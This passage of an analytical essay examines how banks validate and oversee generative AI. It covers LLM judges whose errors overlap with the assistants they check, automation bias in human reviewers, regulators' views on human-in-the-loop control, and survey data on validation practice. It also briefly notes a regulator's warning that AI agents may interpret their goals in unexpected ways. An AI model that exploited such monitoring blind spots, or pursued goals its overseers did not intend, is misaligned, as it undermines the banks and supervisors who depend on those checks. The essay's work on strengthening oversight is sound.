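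| Checks before the clerk sees the answer | Errors missed | Wrong answers that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 170 |
| One checker | 20% | 34 |
| Two checkers, independent misses | 4% | 7 |
| Two checkers, overlapping misses | 12% | 20 |

The second checker misses 20% of all errors in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Goel and colleagues measure overlap with a formula that, for a simple choice between catching and missing an error, comes to:

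κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two independent checkers would both catch an error 64% of the time and both miss it 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. In the overlapping case, they both catch 72% of errors and both miss 12%, so they agree on 84%. This gives a κ of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. κ would be 0 for independent checkers and 1 for identical ones.

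Kim and colleagues found that real models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. (The 60% in the calculation above is a different measure, the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first one missed.) Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but a tempting error can fool both of a bank's checkers too.

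Two models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often than two from different developers, by about 2 percentage points in this comparison and 7 in a larger one of 349 open models. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Both papers studied models that suppliers have since replaced, and neither tested judges on bank documents. If the trend has continued, today's much better models may make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

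A bank that buys its assistant's model and its judge from one supplier should not assume that the judge's errors are independent of the assistant's. The two models may share training data, or one may have been built from the other. Two Meta models with such a connection chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A fault on the supplier's computers could also affect both models at once.

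But using models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

The bank can measure the overlap, meaning the share of the first checker's missed errors that the second also misses. It plants, say, 500 known errors and runs both checkers on them. If the first misses 100 and the second misses 60 of those 100, the estimated overlap is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points.

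Breeden acknowledges that a judge may share the biases of the model it checks, but thinks this mostly comes from asking the judge a badly framed question. He would have people write a list of statements that are true of any compliant message, then have the judge check the message against each one instead of asking it whether the message is "ethical". This should make grading more consistent and give a validator something specific to dispute. But bad framing can't explain the overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because their exam questions had definite answers. A list also covers only failures that somebody thought of. If no statement on it concerns advice to split cash deposits, the judge may let that advice through.

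The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. The FSB advises that comparing one model's output with another's is most helpful when the second model takes a different perspective, for instance by using different data or methods. For the policy assistant, a short program could compare any retention period in an answer with the manual's table. It would miss every error that doesn't involve a number, but it would catch a wrong retention period even if two language models had both learned it in training.

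### Do people notice the errors?

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Sharma, whose framework for banks also includes validation, regards a human in the loop as "the single most important control" against risks such as hallucination. A human reviewer has at least one advantage over an LLM judge, because she did not learn from the same training text as the model. But she usually sees the model's answer before working out her own, and may accept it even when the evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

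In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 management consultants and gave about half of them a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The task was close to an analyst's work: they had to use financial data and interviews to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. Consultants without AI got the right answer about 84% of the time. Those with GPT-4 got it right 70% of the time, or 60% if they had also been trained to use it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding is still relevant because it is about people, who have changed less than the models. However, the consultants worked on the problem with the model, which is somewhat different from approving a finished answer.

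Experience makes human reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

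Rare errors are harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A bank that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half of the answers are wrong could therefore greatly overestimate how well they will catch rarer errors at work.

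Improving a model is still worthwhile. If the same rates applied to a bank's reviewers, reducing the share of wrong answers from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors they missed from 16 to 3 in every 1,000 answers. Missed errors would fall only about fivefold, however, while the model's wrong answers fell tenfold. In Wolfe and colleagues' task, people still found 70% of the rarest tools. Breeden's summary of the psychology, that people who monitor for rare failures seldom spot the unexpected ones, therefore overstates the case, at least for that task.

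None of these participants was checking a language model's text for a bank, so the rates in banks may be quite different. Banks have published little evidence on this. The FSB describes a medium-sized bank whose AI tool extracts data from documents and drafts credit proposals for small firms. The tool gets more than 80% of the data right and has cut the time for a preliminary proposal from over a day to 15 minutes, and credit approvers mostly rate its material as valuable. But nearly a fifth of the extracted data may be wrong, so the bank also needs to know how much of it the approvers correct, which the case study doesn't report.

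Another of the FSB's examples looks more favourable to human review. A large bank has an AI agent that proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and analysts approve each rule before the bank uses it. An analyst can test a proposed rule on past transactions whose outcomes the bank knows. A clerk who asks the assistant about passport copies can't check its answer as easily, because she asked only because she didn't know it herself. She can catch an error only if she opens the manual, and the busier she is, the less likely she is to do so.

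### What officials would rely on

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB warned that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before they used the technology.

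At the invented bank, this would make the head of branches responsible for whether clerks follow the passport rules, regardless of whether they learned them from the assistant or a colleague. He would then have a reason to care about the assistant's error rate even if a clerk approved every answer. But responsibility only gives him a motive to look for errors, and it may also tempt him to report fewer of them, so the bank would still need someone else to measure the rate.

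In its June draft, the FSB says it is a common misconception about AI that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. These conditions are nearly the same as the competence, influence and incentives that US agencies required for effective challenge in 2011, but the FSB applies them to whoever supervises an AI system day to day.

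It describes banks rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, tracking how often they override the AI, and investigating reviewers who approve everything. The last check can be quite powerful. If 1.7% of answers are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those, she should reject about six answers in 500. The chance that she would reject none is:

(1 − 0.017 × 0.70)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%

A reviewer who approves 500 answers in a row is therefore very probably not reading them properly, unless the assistant has improved.

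In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB kept a role for human approval. It called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses of AI agents and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the FSB dropped its earlier suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final guidance is compatible with the doubts that officials expressed in May, since a person who approves ten large payments a day will probably check each one more carefully than a person who approves a thousand small ones.

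The Bank of England (2026) summarised three discussions it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought AI agents made it harder to keep a human in the loop. Several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. They also doubted that validation could continue in its current form as generative AI spread. These were the opinions of firms that would benefit from cheaper controls.

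Members of an expert group expected that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained", according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. If a person had to approve every step, an agent that takes eight steps to open each of 1,000 accounts a day would need 8,000 approvals a day. In June, one of the group's workshops still listed human review as a way to make AI systems more explainable and transparent, alongside adversarial testing and auditable records, according to the minutes.

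### Reviews that catch more errors

Making people think before they see a machine's answer can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a nutrition task with suggestions from a simulated AI. Before seeing a suggestion, some participants had to either make their own decision, wait or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

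For the loan summaries, the bank could have an analyst list a company's guarantees before she opens the model's summary. Doing this for every loan would use up most of the time the model saves. Doing it for a random 5% of loans would take far less time and still show how often the summaries leave something out.

Reviewers also do better if they see errors more often. In a later study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues had people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. After short bursts of images in which weapons were common, with feedback on each response, people missed fewer of the rare weapons but raised more false alarms. A bank could similarly slip known wrong answers into the policy expert's weekly batch and tell her immediately which ones she missed. This would also give the bank an estimate of her detection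 rate, which most banks that rely on human review probably don't have.

Breeden's proposal combines the judge with the reviewer. The judge checks a sample of the messages and passes doubtful ones to a person. A bank could also have the judge read every answer. This can work because errors would no longer be rare among the answers the reviewer sees. In the earlier example, 170 of the policy assistant's 10,000 daily answers are wrong. A judge with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would pass on 136 of these, along with 197 correct answers. The reviewer would see 333 answers, of which 41% are wrong.

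| | Reviewer reads everything | Reviewer reads what the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to read each day | 10,000 | 333 |
| Hours at three minutes each | 500 | 17 |
| Share of errors that the reviewer misses | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong answers caught out of 170 | 119 | 126 |

The miss rates come from Wolfe and colleagues' study of people searching for tools, so the last row is only an illustration. Even if the reviewer missed 15% of the errors in the answers she read, she would catch 116, almost as many as if she had read everything, with a thirtieth of the work. The bank would have to hold back the doubtful answers until she had read them, but could show clerks the relevant sections of the manual in the meantime.

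The weak point is that the reviewer never sees the 34 wrong answers that the judge passes. These will include any mistakes that the judge shares with the assistant. The bank can look for them in a random sample of the passed answers, but a sample of 200 has only about an even chance of containing one. The bank can find out what the judge misses faster by planting many kinds of errors.

### Checking answers and questioning the design

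Even a reviewer or judge that caught every wrong answer would do only part of a challenger's work. For example, a loan officer who reviews the scorecard's estimates one application at a time might see a broker's customer with an estimated 4.0% chance of default, when the true figure is 7.2%. Nothing in the file looks wrong, and the customer has a 93% chance of repaying. The officer could review all 4,000 broker loans carefully and never discover the scorecard's missing term. The validator found it by looking at the broker loans as a group.

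A judge has the same limitation, because someone else decides what it looks for. The policy assistant's developers wanted the judge to ignore missing exceptions. If they had told it to, it would have passed every answer that left one out. Experts who followed the same instruction would have agreed with the judge, so the calibration would have looked fine even though the validator objected to the instruction itself.

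Reviewers can still give a challenger useful evidence. If clerks keep rejecting answers about children's accounts, the record of their rejections may help the validator find the fault in the design. The FSB's draft has banks analyse overrides for this reason. However, someone has to check the record for signs of a design fault, and a clerk who is busy serving a customer is unlikely to do that.

The distinction between checking and challenging doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the work. A validator could give a language model the scorecard's documentation and ask which kinds of borrower the data leave out, and its answer might well include broker customers. NatWest's team already uses simulated customers to test a chatbot, and an AI auditor found most of the planted flaws in clinical prediction models. *Bot's job?*, a Risk.net article, reports that some quantitative analysts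 doubt that AI can validate banks' models, while supervisors cautiously welcome the idea.

A second AI model seems safest for work that a validator can easily check. If it suggests ten possible weaknesses and eight are useless, she loses an hour but still has two leads to follow. Accepting its conclusion that a design is sound is riskier, because she can't see the objections it failed to raise. If it comes from the same supplier as the model under review, it may also share that model's assumptions. The validator should at least write its instructions herself, since the developers might leave out questions they don't want to answer.

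## Can validators still stop or change a deployment?

The policy assistant's validator kept it out of the branches until the developers had dealt with the missing exceptions. The 11 omissions her tests found gave her a reason to object, but she could insist on a change only because the bank had agreed beforehand to follow the limits. Without that agreement, the bank could have launched the assistant despite her findings.

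### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase went ahead with a value-at-risk model despite a warning. The model had none of the problems peculiar to language models. It had one narrow purpose, people inside the bank could read its formulas, and they could compare its estimate with each trading day's profit or loss.

The bank's own inquiry later found a mistake in a spreadsheet. To measure how far a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change of two points is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum. The mistake halves every measured movement, which makes the market look calmer than it is.

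Anyone who checked the formula could have found this mistake, and an internal group had noticed that the spreadsheets were error-prone. But the group lacked influence over the office, which had just exceeded its risk limit, and a better specification wouldn't have given the group that influence.

This case shows that effective challenge can fail even on a fully specified model, so sceptics shouldn't assume that it always worked before language models. A single case can't show how often it fails.

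### JPMorgan's rules today

JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes reviewers with much more power. An independent unit called Model Risk Governance and Review approves new models and material changes to existing ones before anyone uses them. It considers whether a model suits its specific purpose, challenges the method and assumptions, and can require more tests.

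The unit also has to approve each model's tier, which depends on the model's complexity, the exposure involved and how much the bank relies on it. The invented bank's validator could dispute the lending department's low tier only after the department had picked it, whereas a department at JPMorgan would need the unit's agreement first, provided the bank counted the assistant as a model.

The bank can grant exceptions that let staff use a model before it is reviewed or approved. The unit may then require precautions, such as limits on trading. Exceptions are reasonable in an emergency, but a department in a hurry will also ask for them, so it would help to know how many the bank grants and how long they last. The bank doesn't give these figures in its account of model risk.

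That account covers models and estimates based on "machine learning or artificial intelligence techniques". It doesn't mention generative AI by name, and it doesn't report whether the unit has ever refused a model or had one changed. This omission is weak evidence either way, because annual reports are meant to inform investors about large risks. A bank would have little reason to tell them about rejected proposals, even if it turned down a fifth of those its developers made.

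### Risk.net's canvass of 13 banks

Risk.net asked 13 banks about language models for *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, shortly before the US agencies replaced SR 11-7. According to the summary on its *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The other 11, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk. The banks were under pressure to manage the risks of hundreds or thousands of new applications.

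Most of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed had chosen something other than validation by default, but this doesn't show how common either policy is. Even if the 13 were a random sample, two out of 13 would be compatible with anything from 2% to 45% of all banks. The sample is unlikely to be random, because reporters usually approach large banks that are willing to talk.

It also compares policies, which may differ from what validators do. A bank that validates every language model might spend a morning on each, while a bank that decides by risk might spend three months on a model that summarises loan files and none on one that drafts emails. The second bank could easily provide more effective challenge. But a flexible policy also lets a bank skip validation entirely, and most banks had done so for assistants such as Copilot by calling them productivity tools.

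Sharma, who wants banks to validate every generative system, works at Citi, one of the banks in the canvass. His framework is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of Citi's practice.

### Which AI systems get validated

Surveys cover more banks than the canvass does. ProSight (2026), an association for financial professionals that runs a model validation consortium, surveyed model risk staff before the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April. It found that 59% of institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. A separate AI committee or working group was responsible for AI policy at 28% of institutions, up from 4%.

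A separate inventory could be a good idea, since a list designed for scorecards has no field for prompts or a supplier's model version. But the inventory in which a bank puts a system has a strong connection with whether anyone validates it:

| How the bank records the AI system | Never validates it | Validates it at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| As a model | 13% | 87% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 42% | 58% |
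| As a tool that isn't a model | 60% | 40% |

The 13% and 58% are ProSight's figures subtracted from 100%. Some of the difference is probably sensible, because banks are likely to classify their riskier systems as models. But if a bank moves the same loan-summary application from the model inventory to a new AI inventory, its validators may stop reviewing it even though nobody decided that it no longer needs validation.

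The survey came before SR 26-2, so the agencies' exclusion of generative AI can't have caused this shift. ProSight says the guidance keeps these systems out of model inventories, but this goes too far, since a bank can still choose to list an assistant as a model.

*Model Risk Benchmarking*, Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, also found a move towards separate governance. A majority had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented. A validator with a finding may, for example, have to persuade the AI committee that approves uses, the technology department that owns the assistant and the model risk department that employs her. Each could reasonably think that the decision belongs to another.

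### Checks after launch

Human review was the most common way institutions told ProSight they review and control AI, at 71%. Only 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable, 10% tested for hallucinations and 6% for bias. Many banks have little to test so far, since only 29% had any AI use in continuous operation under structured governance. Still, 44% didn't monitor or test individual uses, and 31% did so only ad hoc.

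WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in Risk.net's benchmarking study used tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI worked. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered (banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system) did so. They tracked measures such as how many errors reviewers detected and how often they referred a case to somebody else. Two challenger banks, which are newer competitors, did the same.

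If those six banks make up the one in five, about 30 banks answered the question, and only about two of the 24 that weren't systemically important formally measured their reviewers.

Many banks also lack records of use. In WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, only one firm, a specialist European lender, reported keeping and reviewing a complete record of its generative models' prompts and outputs. Roughly half of the banks kept logs but used them mainly for audits or to investigate incidents.

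A validator needs logs to challenge anything after launch. The policy assistant's weekly check depends on them, and so did the discovery that the lending department was using its assistant for loan proposals. Without logs, the validator would have had only a suspicion, which the department could have denied. Where a bank keeps logs for audits, she could probably get most of what she needs by asking for a random sample each week.

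*Model Risk Benchmarking* also reports that many banks don't document what they will do if one of their highest-risk models fails. Validation before deployment was strong, but banks, including some large lenders, often handled later breaches of limits case by case. A validator at such a bank has most of her influence before the launch. Once clerks depend on an assistant, she has to argue for switching it off while the head of branches asks what they should use instead. The policy assistant's approval avoided this argument by settling before the launch when to switch the assistant off and what clerks would use instead.

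### Would a bank stop using a model?

SR 11-7 treated changes made to models because of validation as a sign of influence, but banks rarely publish records of these changes. ProSight comes closest to measuring influence by asking what happens when a periodic review finds a severe problem. 40% of respondents said their institution would pause the model until the problem is fixed.

The other 60% didn't say so. Some of their institutions may have good alternatives, such as adjusting the output or limiting the model to safe cases. A bank has to keep estimating its credit losses even when the model has a fault. It can do without a policy assistant much more easily, so the share that would pause one might be higher.

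But what people say their bank would do can differ from what it does. Fourteen percent of respondents said that their institution stops using a vendor that fails to meet its requirements for documentation, validation or testing. Yet 96% said that their institution hadn't ended any vendor relationships for such reasons in the past three years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 10% of respondents gave both answers. It's hard to believe that their vendors always met the requirements, since only 2% of respondents thought vendors described the opaque parts of their models very or extremely well.

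Institutions more often keep the vendor and take other measures. In the same survey, 54% issue a validation finding, 49% reconsider the model's risk rating, and 44% monitor it more often. Will Kutteh, who directs ProSight's validation consortium, said institutions are "beholden" to their vendors because building their own models can cost too much.

This is likely to be at least as true of general-purpose models, which few banks could afford to train. The policy assistant's validator couldn't make the supplier fix the omissions either, so she had the developers work around them. A validator who can't change a supplier's model may still change much about how the bank uses it, as long as she doesn't rely on threatening to end the contract.

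### Staff and skills

Challenge also requires staff. In a 2024 survey by RMA, an association of bank risk managers, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people for internal model validation and wanted 18 more, which put them about 14% below what they considered ideal. Most departments would like more staff, so this isn't strong evidence of a shortage by itself. But RMA also found that some current staff had to take on work beyond their core competence, which is a more serious problem because their job is to dispute experts' decisions.

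Two years later, respondents from banks of all sizes still reported too few staff in ProSight's survey. The most common obstacles to expanding validation were cost (69%), talent (55%) and resources (55%).

The workload has grown in the meantime. *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, from Moody's, covers a survey of 79 model risk leaders that Risk.net conducted with Moody's in January and February 2026. Every bank reported having more models than two years earlier, and at 17% of investment banks the number had risen by more than half. Moody's sells model management software and so benefits from rapid growth, but Risk.net's benchmarking also found teams whose AI workload was growing while their resources stayed flat.

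The smallest inventories in that study held 25 to 74 models, and the largest, at one systemically important US bank, held 2,500 to 4,999. A bank with 2,500 models and RMA's average of 115 validators, each working 220 days a year, would have 25,300 working days a year for validation. If a validation like the policy assistant's took one person twelve weeks, or 60 working days, the team could complete about 420 a year and would need about six years to cover the inventory.

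No plausible team could fully validate thousands of applications, even though a bank with so many models probably employs more validators than average and most models need less time. The choice of what to leave out is therefore important, and validators need some say in it.

In Moody's survey, 67% of banks in investment banking, 58% in retail and 52% in commercial banking rated their governance as mature. These ratings and ProSight's seemingly contradictory results can both be true, because a bank may have an excellent process for its scorecards and hardly any for its assistants. The respondents were also rating departments that they lead.

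Automation might relieve some of the pressure. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, from the same benchmarking series, reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated their tests of generative models. Few let an LLM judge support sign-off without a person involved. Involving a person is sensible while judges and models share so many errors, although a validator with many automated reports to approve in a short time may not read them carefully.

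In an undated interview with RBC Borealis, Greg Kirczenow of Royal Bank of Canada said that outside companies' validation software wasn't suited to financial firms, and that his team was working with the bank's researchers on its own adversarial tests. He thinks most users want to know that somebody is responsible for checking a model and can fix its mistakes, rather than get an explanation of how it works. He didn't describe a case in which his team had stopped or changed a system, so the interview is better evidence of a validator's aims than of his influence.

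### Rigour and organisational structure

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure", so putting validators in a separate department is not enough to make a review good.

This is true, and useful to a small bank. If only two people there understand credit models, each can review the other's work. A separate department whose reviewer doesn't understand the models would be more independent on paper but would find fewer problems. JPMorgan's case also supports the agencies, since the bank had people whose job was to review the model and still used the model anyway.

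Even with that sentence, independence is still part of the agencies' definition of effective challenge. The guidance also warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. Most institutions still provide independence through reporting lines. ProSight found that 89% of institutions had model risk staff report to an independent control group, such as the risk department.

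Rigour and structure aren't entirely separate. Suppose the policy assistant's validator had reported to the head of branches, who wanted the launch and would decide her bonus. She might have run the same tests, but she would have found it harder to insist that a true answer counted as an error if it left out an exception. A rigorous reviewer can still lose an argument about what to measure, and her report won't necessarily show that the argument took place.

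Structure is also easier for outsiders to check than rigour. An examiner can find out in an hour who employs the validators and who sets their pay, but judging the rigour of a review requires reading the tests and perhaps repeating some of them. If examiners rely less on structure and don't spend more time on the tests, a bank could weaken its validators without attracting much attention.

### The end of criticism for non-compliance

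The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, so an examiner who finds an unvalidated scorecard has to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, so examiners have even less text to cite there.

Bankers have a fair complaint about the old approach. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, another report from the benchmarking study, describes banks that use scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. If examiners criticise missing paperwork, a bank will produce it, and a validator who spends a month updating the file on a minor forecasting model can't spend that month testing loan summaries. About 30% of institutions in ProSight's survey already left their lowest-risk models unvalidated, and the new guidance makes that choice easier to defend.

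Whether validators gain from the change depends on what the bank does with the time saved. A team of ten that spends 30% of its hours on minor models could free three people for generative AI, or the bank could cut three jobs. The early signs aren't encouraging. *Model Risk Benchmarking* describes flat resources, and *From gatekeeper to coach*, based on the same data, refers to cuts.

The case that the change weakens validators is about bargaining power. Imagine that the invented bank can earn an extra $600,000 by launching an assistant three months early, before validation is complete. The department that wants it thinks there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $5 million, and that validation would find the fault. The expected loss from launching early is:

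0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

The department launches. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an examiner will criticise the bank for skipping validation, and that the remedial work would cost $3 million. This adds $600,000 to the expected cost, bringing it to $700,000. That is more than the bank would earn, so the department waits for the validator.

If the department's 2% is right, the threat of criticism has made the bank give up $600,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000, which is the sort of waste bankers complain about. But if the chance of a fault is 20%, the expected loss is $1 million and the bank is better off waiting. The department has an incentive to believe the lower figure, and the validator may not be able to prove the higher one until she has run the tests the department wants to skip.

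There is only partial data on how often examiners used this power on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the OCC had issued 17 AI-related "matters requiring attention", formal findings that a bank must address, since fiscal year 2020. That is few for about five years, and the total covers every kind of AI. The removal of criticism may therefore change less than either side expects. But the low number doesn't show that the power was useless, since the threat of a finding may have been enough to make banks act.

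The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and issued no such matters. Many of the banks managed the risks of AI and machine learning satisfactorily. But some classified these models as low risk, which could mean less frequent evaluation and looser governance, and all seven provided limited information on how they checked for bias. These findings predate most banks' use of language models, but they still show why it is useful for outsiders to check a bank's risk tiers. Validators who accept a low tier may never examine the model closely enough to discover that the tier was wrong.

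GAO based its report on documents and interviews. The interviews included seven federal regulators, six industry groups and only four depository institutions, and GAO cautions that they don't represent all companies. One regional institution was piloting a chatbot that answered employees' questions about policies and procedures, much like the policy assistant. Representatives of one large bank told GAO that hallucinations were a key reason for banks to avoid generative AI in credit underwriting. If a bank avoids a use, its validators have nothing to stop, so a small number of refusals can also reflect caution.

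Validators can still base some objections on the law. *From gatekeeper to coach* opens with a large bank that had moved its credit decisions to opaque machine learning models. A model risk manager asked an uncomfortable question about the change, because fair lending rules require banks to tell applicants why they were turned down. SR 26-2 does not change the legal basis for such an objection. No comparable rule covers an internal assistant that is merely wrong more often than its owner admits.

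Lawsuits may give banks another reason to listen to validators. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a low base, because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021.

Banks may also hesitate to dismantle validation if they expect the rules to tighten again. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that experienced model risk managers expect separate guidance for generative AI and agents. Supervisors wrote SR 11-7 after the industry's own practice had matured, and they could do the same for these systems. Risk.net's *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* found that the new US guidance had a mixed reception, and that most banks expected scrutiny of model risk to be lighter in the United States but tighter in Europe. A bank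 that operates in both places may therefore keep a strong validation team to satisfy its European supervisors.

In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the US agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

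### What examiners asked in 2026

In June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked about human review, emergency shutdowns and whether AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, according to PYMNTS, which relayed a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Inference is harder to control than access, because an assistant that can't open personnel files might still infer from calendars and emails that the bank is about to dismiss somebody.

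The examiners also asked about contingency plans, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards for governance and security.

By October, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking about advanced models. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that they asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank feared that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had thought, so they were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

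Shutting down a model in an emergency is a weak point at some banks. For the first half of 2026, the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports that 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates this result because the 72% combines two different answers, and a bank may still have some measures in place in the area where it is least prepared.

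By refusing to approve a system, a validator can keep it out of use until the developers fix it, whereas a shutdown comes after the first wrong payments have gone out. The questions reported in June and October were mostly about access, vendors, security and control of systems already in use. None was about whether a validator had objected to a system and what the bank did next.

An examiner could ask whether validators can still stop or change a deployment without settling whether anyone can validate a general-purpose model. The bank would have to produce its validators' last ten objections to generative applications, the decision on each, and any later test.
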